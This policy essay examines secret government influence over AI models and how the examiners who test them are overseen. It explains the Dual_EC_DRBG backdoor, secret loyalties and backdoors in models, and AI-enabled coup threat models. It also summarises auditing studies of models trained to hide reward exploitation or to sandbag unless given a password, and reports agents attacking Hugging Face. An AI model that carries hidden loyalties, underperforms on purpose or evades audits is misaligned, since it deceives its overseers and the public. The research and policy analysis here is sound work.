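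China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much vaguer. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep its secrets, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for help. The law does not list the kinds of help, so its wording covers changing a model as easily as handing over a file. Some lawyers reply that these articles state a general duty and do not give the agencies power to order a particular act. Even if they are right, a Chinese developer could not rely on their reading. The law lets the developer complain about an agency's conduct to a higher-level agency or another part of the government, but no independent court is likely to take its side.

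China also has less need for secret orders than the other three countries, at least at home, because its published standards already require chatbots to protect the national image. Secret orders would be more useful to China for changing how a model treats foreigners.

In the United States, an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can require a company to provide the "technical assistance necessary" for surveillance, while keeping the surveillance secret and interfering as little as possible with the company's service. The statute is about acquiring information. It might cover an order to copy a suspect's chats, but an order to make a model more sympathetic to American policy would not acquire any information. The FBI can issue national security letters without a judge's approval, but only to obtain certain customer records, so it cannot use them to make a company change a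 model.

A federal appeals court considered similar wording in a criminal wiretap law in 2003. The FBI had been listening to conversations in a car through its built-in emergency system, and doing so stopped the system from working for the driver. The court ruled that this interfered more than the law allowed. By the same reasoning, a court might reject an order that made a model noticeably worse for its user. This reasoning would protect users less against a change that nobody notices.

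It is also unclear whether an American court can make a company create something new. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. It relied on a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to support their own powers, but dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

A company that receives a foreign-intelligence order can challenge it before a special court that mostly sits in secret. Yahoo challenged one such demand and lost in 2008. Users have much more trouble getting a hearing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and campaigners because they could not prove that the government was watching them.

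A state may also get a company's help without using any of these laws. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. An AI developer could likewise agree to change its model secretly. In the United States this might deceive its customers, and the FTC can punish companies for that.

### The random-number standard

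The best-documented case of an intelligence agency influencing a widely trusted technology involves NIST, which now houses the American testing centre. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers a computer uses to make its keys can read its messages. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four ways to generate random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others.

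The method uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point on the curve by a number, but working out the number from the result is not feasible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ*, then uses a coordinate of *sP* as the next value of *s*.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate, so an eavesdropper can try all 65,536 possibilities to recover *sQ*. Multiplying that by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the generator's next secret and so all its later output. To everyone else the numbers still look random enough to use.

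Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not claim that the NSA knew *d*, and NIST left the method in the standard. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to weaken encryption and said that the NSA had become "the sole editor" of a standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it dropped the method from the final version of its revised standard in 2015. The NSA has never admitted knowing *d*, so the case that it planted a backdoor is strong but circumstantial.

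NIST also changed the way it writes standards. In 2014 an outside committee told it to hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and, when necessary, reject it. In 2016 NIST adopted a written process that commits it to openness, public comment and technical merit. Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

The weakness may not have stayed under American control. In 2015 the firewall maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, presumably with one whose *d* the intruder knew.

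### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

The NSA helped write the random-number standard that other people used, whereas a tester who sends prompts to a model and reads the replies does not change the model. To do what the NSA apparently did, an examiner would have to change the weights, influence the training or, as the closest equivalent, persuade the developer to build in something the government had supplied, such as a filter, training examples or software. The guidance on AI agents that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October is much less worrying, because it is plainly worded advice that any engineer can read and choose not to follow.

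Outsiders would also find it harder to catch tampering with a model. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published standard to show that a hidden key was possible. Nobody can read a frontier model's weights the way an expert can read a standard, and most American developers don't publish their weights.

In other respects a model is a worse target than a standard. The number *d* works every time, while a model's behaviour varies from one reply to the next. Later training might also weaken or remove a hidden behaviour. A standard can last for decades inside thousands of products, but developers replace their models every few months, so a state would have to repeat the work or get the old model to influence the new one.

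### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three kinds of behaviour that tampering with a model can produce. They worry least about a general political slant, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. They think backdoors, which change the model's behaviour when a trigger appears, are already feasible. The most sophisticated kind is a secret loyalty, in which the model acts somewhat like a human double agent and looks for ways to advance someone's interests without waiting for a trigger.

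Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term more broadly. They say a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, they compare such models by how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour and how freely the model chooses what to do. A model that praises one minister whenever it sees a certain phrase is narrow on both counts. A model that works out that it is advising a foreign ministry, and then slants its advice to suit another government, is broad on both and much harder to test for.

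Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence for the broad kind, but expect this may change soon. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July followed a plan for days and coordinated with hundreds of others, so models seem to be gaining at least some of the missing abilities.

The real cases so far are minor. Banerjee and Aarne cite a lone security researcher who planted text that let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. They seem to mean xAI's Grok 4, which searched for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. This was hardly a secret loyalty, since users could see the searches and xAI said it had not intended the behaviour, but it does show how easily a model can come to defer to its owner.

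### Could a loyal model help someone seize power?

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research nonprofit, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could help a small group seize power. People who attempt a coup need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and many coups have failed because too few of them cooperated. If AI systems could do that work, plotters would need fewer people to cooperate.

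The report describes three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only them. Someone could give widely used systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the models they help build. Or a small group could keep the most powerful abilities, such as weapons design or hacking, to itself. The report recommends audits for secret loyalties, strong security at AI companies and rules that stop AI from helping with a coup. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is a personal judgement, because there is no record of similar events to base it on.

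One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* was equally afraid of hackers, who could impersonate a trusted leader or alter the training code. This extends the argument more than it disputes it, since better security helps against both threats.

Another criticism is that measures against coups could make other disasters more likely. Suppose that a takeover by AI systems that nobody controls would be ten times as bad as a takeover by people. A rule that makes a human coup one percentage point less likely does more harm than good if it makes an AI takeover more than 0.1 percentage points more likely. A rule that spreads access to powerful models among many groups might increase the risk of an AI takeover in this way. Audits probably would not, because they could find hidden aims that serve an AI takeover as well as those that serve a human coup.

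A harder problem is that heads of government, who are among the people best placed to carry out such a coup, also control the agencies that would do official audits. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. It presents a more optimistic view of defence, partly because loyalties at different companies would be unrelated, so one company's model could check another's. That seems right if a disloyal employee is responsible. But a government could give the same secret order to every developer in its country, and then the models checking each other would have the same loyalty. A model from another country would be a better check.

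### Can examiners find a hidden aim?

The few experiments so far suggest that examiners can sometimes find a model's hidden aim, depending on what they have access to. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. According to a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

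Four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The experiment also cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the data, because the successful teams had both.

Later that year, UK AISI and its partners ran a harder game, which tested for hidden ability rather than hidden loyalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless they saw a password. The other team had to work out which ones these were. It spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activity, but found only one of the two and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

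The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. They found the deliberately underperforming model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Retraining on a single correct example was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend retraining more for removing hidden underperformance than for detecting it.

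The largest experiment suggests that deeper access is not always better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely disclosed. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

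The investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model, by using a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to complete. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. On models that had learned it from written descriptions, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time, even after the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment. On models that had learned it from example conversations and then had the same concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

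These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools for reading a model's internal activity, but did not let the investigator see the training data, which seems to have mattered most in Marks's experiment. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* likewise found that a hidden loyalty to one politician, trained into small models, was hard to detect with prompts but detectable in the training data. The AI investigator in Sheshadri's study was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use its tools well, so a stronger one might get more out of the same access.

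False alarms would be a serious problem if a government used these methods to accuse a company. Suppose one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and an audit detects 58% of these models but also flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the audit would catch about six of the ten with a secret loyalty and wrongly flag 99 without one. An alarm should therefore lead to a search of the training records before any accusation.

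### Access that can find tampering can also enable it

Access to training data and to a copy of the model that the examiner can retrain seems to help most with finding tampering, but it is also the most useful access for tampering. An examiner who knows how a developer chooses its data and what its audits look for also knows what the audits would miss. An examiner who can retrain a copy can keep adjusting a change until the audits no longer detect it. The examiner would still need to get the change into the version that customers use, either by breaking into the developer's systems or by using a law like the ones above to make the developer cooperate.

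Developers can let examiners inspect the training data without being able to add to it, and retrain only a copy of the model, which the developer then destroys. They can also compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file, and compare it before and after the examination. A matching fingerprint shows that the examiner did not alter that file, but not that the file was free of tampering before the examination or that customers are getting the same one.

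Fingerprints also offer little protection if the developer is under a secret order, because it could give examiners one model and customers another. To catch that, someone outside the government's reach would have to test the model that customers use. Under the June directive, the foreign testers best placed to do so would have lost their access to Anthropic's newest models.

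## Who oversees the examiners

The American officials who test AI models answer mostly to other officials in the executive branch. Congress, auditors and judges can check them in some ways, but usually only after someone learns of a problem. Under the August framework, very few people outside the government would be able to learn of one.

### One model's path to release

Suppose an American developer finishes a closed model in early March and offers it to the government. The NSA runs its classified benchmark on the model, and the NSA director designates the model as covered. Agencies test it for 30 days. Trusted partners such as banks and power companies get it in April, and the public gets it in May.

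Suppose also that the officials do the job badly. A bug in the benchmark counts every crashed program as a successful break-in, so the model scores too high. The model finds a software flaw, and a tester tells the NSA's hackers about it but never tells the software's maker. A White House adviser gets a friend's bank onto the list of trusted partners in place of a better-qualified rival.

The table estimates what each outside party could see and do, based on the order, press accounts of the framework and general American law. Officials can choose to reveal more.

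| | Designation | Government testing | Choice of partners | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | May learn the result; has no right of appeal | Sees the prompts if the model runs on its servers; can withdraw | Helps to choose | Sets the date; can publish its own tests |
| Congress | Can ask for a classified briefing | Can hold closed hearings | Can subpoena the list | Can hold public hearings and change the law |
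| Inspectors general | Can audit the benchmark, with limits on intelligence matters | Can investigate misuse and hear staff complaints | Can investigate favouritism | Can publish unclassified findings |
| GAO | Has limited reach at the NSA | Can audit the civilian agencies' part | Can audit how civilian agencies chose | Can test the product as a customer |
| Courts | Can rarely act unless the label causes legal harm | Can hear a contract claim, if secrecy allows | Can hear a rejected company that proves harm | Can review a formal ban |
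| Press | Relies on leaks | Relies on leaks | Can request records, and sue for them | Can test the product |
| Public | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Sees only what partners announce | Can use the model, but may not know if anyone reviewed it |

The developer has the best chance of catching the bug, if the agencies share their assessment. The developer could also see that its model had found the software flaw, if the test ran on the developer's own servers. The rival bank probably doesn't know it was a candidate, so it has no reason to complain.

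Someone on the examiners' staff could report all of this. Federal law lets intelligence employees take classified complaints to an inspector general, and from there to the congressional intelligence committees. But that works only if inspectors general can annoy the administration without being fired. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

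### The government's refusal to publish the framework

The June order doesn't require the White House to publish the framework, and officials never planned to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some of the companies under examination know much more about it than the public does. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline.

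Nobody has to announce the results of a review, or even that one took place, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows about the review of GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's Sam Altman chose to mention in September that the company had submitted the model and that the process had been "productive".

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure published, partly because Congress was trying to write its own rules without having seen the administration's.

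Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September, the nonprofit sued that office, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group argued in its complaint that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the process.

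The government answered on 30 October by withholding everything, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of what it withheld, which comes to 60 pages:

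- a seven-page framework dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government offered as its record of the legal authority for the scheme;
- 46 pages of messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release.

The messages in the index begin on 25 June, so officials were clearing customers more than a month before the framework was finished. The index does not name any model, but Politico reported the White House's request about GPT-5.6 on the same day, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to vetted users a day later. The government also says that the partners come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose names and officials approve them.

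One of the stronger reasons for withholding is that FOIA protects confidential business information, which ordinarily includes customer lists. But the customer list is also where favouritism would be easiest to hide.

The case for withholding the framework itself looks weaker. The government relies partly on a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information, but a review procedure does not seem to fit that category. It also claims the privilege for internal deliberation, which usually covers drafts and advice rather than finished policies. The privilege for presidential communications can cover a final document, but in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely.

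The strongest ground for withholding the records is that the framework is classified. The government says that releasing them could cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the official definition of top secret. But officials showed the framework to company staff at the White House on 4 August, and only people with clearances may see classified documents. It is unclear whether everyone in the room had a clearance. A judge can read the document in private and decide whether the classification is proper, though judges seldom overrule the government. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

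Even if Protect Democracy wins, the ruling will not cover records that only the NSA holds, because the NSA is not a defendant. FOIA cases can also last for years, while developers replace their models every few months.

### A testing centre run from the White House

CAISSI, the civilian testing centre, used to be the most open part of the American system. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. By 9 June, The Wall Street Journal was reporting that the White House had tightened its control over the centre.

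Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that its reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The argument is good because secrecy protects very little when anyone can download the model and repeat the test. There is no public sign of a reply, and the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

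Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. That choice now looks well informed. In October, The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men in about April to help manage the centre, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

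In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and AP published no document confirming their account. But their account fits the October report, which cited a White House official. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions and instead gave a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force and a forthcoming report on AI risks.

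The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. AP does not say why either man left, so their departures are not evidence that anyone altered a finding. But they have left the centre without a permanent leader who could resist if someone tried.

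A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made, which is a reasonable explanation. AP reports an unattributed argument that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs on a budget of $10 million. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is unusual for a company under examination, though OpenAI may prefer a capable civilian tester to the alternatives.

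The move weakens oversight, and better coordination doesn't fix that. The Commerce Department has an inspector general, but the White House has none. FOIA applies to Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices, as the lawsuit shows, but not to the president's closest advisers. An official who wanted a finding softened could therefore ask for that where fewer people can investigate.

### What Congress and its watchdogs can reach

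The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The NSA could argue that testing a commercial model is cybersecurity rather than intelligence work, and so tell the committees less. The committees would probably get a briefing if they insisted, but their members could not discuss it in public.

Congress will have more reason to insist from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations into AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties with industry. It is less clear who would lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees. Most of the promises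 concern companies, and Congress can question Sam Altman in a televised hearing more easily than it can obtain a classified benchmark from the NSA.

The executive branch can also resist a subpoena for years. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. Congress can usually get results faster through its control of spending. The June order relies on existing funds, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so Congress could refuse to fund the scheme unless the administration published the procedure.

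GAO can audit Commerce, the Treasury and CISA in the normal way, but it has less power at the NSA. It can usually sue an agency that refuses to hand over a record, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, intelligence agencies must cooperate with GAO but can generally withhold information about their capabilities and operations. Clayton, who now holds that office and chairs the Super Intelligence Force, could rewrite the directive.

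GAO could argue that benchmarking a commercial model is not an intelligence activity. That argument is good for the bug in the hypothetical benchmark but poor for what the NSA's hackers did with the software flaw. GAO did not need any agency's permission for its covert tests of chatbots, but those tests examined the companies' products, not the government's own testing.

The defence secretary can similarly stop the Pentagon's inspector general from carrying out an audit that involves intelligence matters if national security requires it, although Congress must then hear the reasons.

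The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board barely functions, though it seems well suited to review the examiners because its members can read classified material without working for the agencies they review. Trump removed three members in January 2025, leaving one, and the board needs three for a quorum. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold, and the board does not appear to have regained a quorum since. Congress also created the board to review measures against terrorism, so tests of a model's hacking ability would fit its remit only loosely.

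### Can a court decide a case about a secret test?

The state-secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber testing secret equipment had crashed, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. The report became public about half a century later, and it contained little about the secret equipment but a good deal about the aircraft's poor maintenance.

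A developer might face the same obstacle if it claimed that the NSA had kept a copy of its weights in breach of a classified testing agreement. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that if secrecy prevents judges from deciding a contract case, they should leave both sides where they were. The NSA would then keep the weights. An older rule, from *Totten v. United States* (1876), bars lawsuits over secret spying contracts. It probably does not cover an agreement to test a model, but might cover one to use the model in operations.

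Courts are much more useful when the government acts openly. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon because officials had announced their decision and written a memo to justify it. A company that officials quietly leave off the list of trusted partners has nothing comparable to show a judge. A developer should therefore prefer a testing agreement with an unclassified contract and a classified annex, so that a court could at least enforce the unclassified part.

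### Britain and the EU

UK AISI has no statute of its own. Ministers created it, and they could close it or stop its reports without asking Parliament. But it has been more open than its American counterpart. It published the 19 unauthorised actions from its own tests, and its director has told a parliamentary committee which models his staff could not examine. The National Audit Office can check how it spends its money.

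Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to the institute as part of a government department, but it exempts anything that comes from or relates to GCHQ, and officials don't have to show that release would do any harm. An outsider could therefore learn something about a test the institute ran alone but almost nothing about one it ran with GCHQ. The American centre published its evaluations until the White House told it to stop, so a record of publishing is little assurance that it will continue. A statute could at least require an annual report to Parliament.

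Developers have a firmer check in the EU, where they can ask the courts to annul a binding decision by the Commission. The Commission and large technology companies have fought many such cases, and each side has won some. The European Ombudsman can also investigate complaints about how the AI Office treats people.

These checks protect companies well against examiners who bully them, but do less for everyone else when examiners are too lenient. A campaign group that wants to challenge the Commission for going easy on a model must normally show that the decision concerns it directly and individually, which few groups can. It can request documents, but EU law protects inspections and commercial interests from disclosure unless there is an overriding public interest in release.

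### Which remedies survive the argument for secrecy?

On 3 December the White House said each company in its accord would hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The White House has set no date for anyone to audit the government's own tests. Several proposals would help, though secrecy is a much stronger objection to some than to others.

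Publishing the procedure is the easiest step, since officials could do it without revealing any of the tests. FOIA already requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government says no part of the framework can be separated this way, which is hard to believe when the press has already described its main features.

Test results need more care. An agency could publish a summary of each test 90 days after a model's release, or once software makers have fixed the flaws it found, whichever is later. The summary would give the number of attempts, the general kind of task and the result. Outside evaluators could compare it with their own results, which would help them spot a score inflated by a bug. If the developer never released the model, the summary might have to wait for years.

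Outside reviewers with security clearances could rerun part of the benchmark and read the testers' records. Every extra person might leak, but if 200 officials already know the benchmark, five reviewers would add only 2.5% to that number. A greater danger is that the reviewers would depend on the executive branch for their clearances and their jobs. Trump removed three members of the privacy board despite their fixed six-year terms.

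An appeal against designation would probably catch the bug sooner, because the developer knows its model well and has a reason to look. Its cleared staff could read the transcripts that decided the result, and a panel from outside the NSA could rule within ten days. The agency could fairly object that the developer would train its next model on the tasks it had seen. The agency would have to retire those tasks, but it would lose few if it showed only 10 out of 500. Appeals would only correct results that were too harsh, though, because a developer would have no reason to complain if a bug made its dangerous model look weak.

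Limits on reusing test results raise no real secrecy problem, since a ban on giving software flaws to the NSA's hackers reveals nothing about the flaws. The agency would object because it would lose something useful. But such a ban is hard to enforce without a record of what the examiners did.

The August framework requires access logs, according to Axios, but it is unclear whether the logs also record what the examiners ask and what they take away. A full log would be as sensitive as the benchmark, so it would have to stay classified, but an inspector general could hold a copy. If the log showed that the model had found 40 flaws and software makers had heard about only 39, the inspector could ask why one was not reported. The agency could also file a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a court, which would expose any later change without revealing the entries. These measures would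 not detect tests that an agency ran on an unlogged copy of the model, which is another reason to test on the developer's servers.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Its more detailed plan is for the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Contractors or universities run these centres for the government. The centres are well suited to secret work because they already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

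The centres are much less independent of the government. They depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The NSA sponsors one of the four that the federation names, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre sponsored by the NSA would be good at finding a bug in the benchmark, but might hesitate to report that the NSA had misused a software flaw. An Energy Department laboratory would be a better choice, because it has similar expertise and a different sponsor.

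The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money. The assessor can avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark once, before any model arrives, and then checking only a sample of the results. That would leave most of the 30-day window for testing.

The plan would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Secrecy is a very weak objection to publishing them, because a criterion such as "processes payments for at least a million customers" reveals nothing about any model. The rival bank could see that it qualified and ask why officials had chosen a smaller one.
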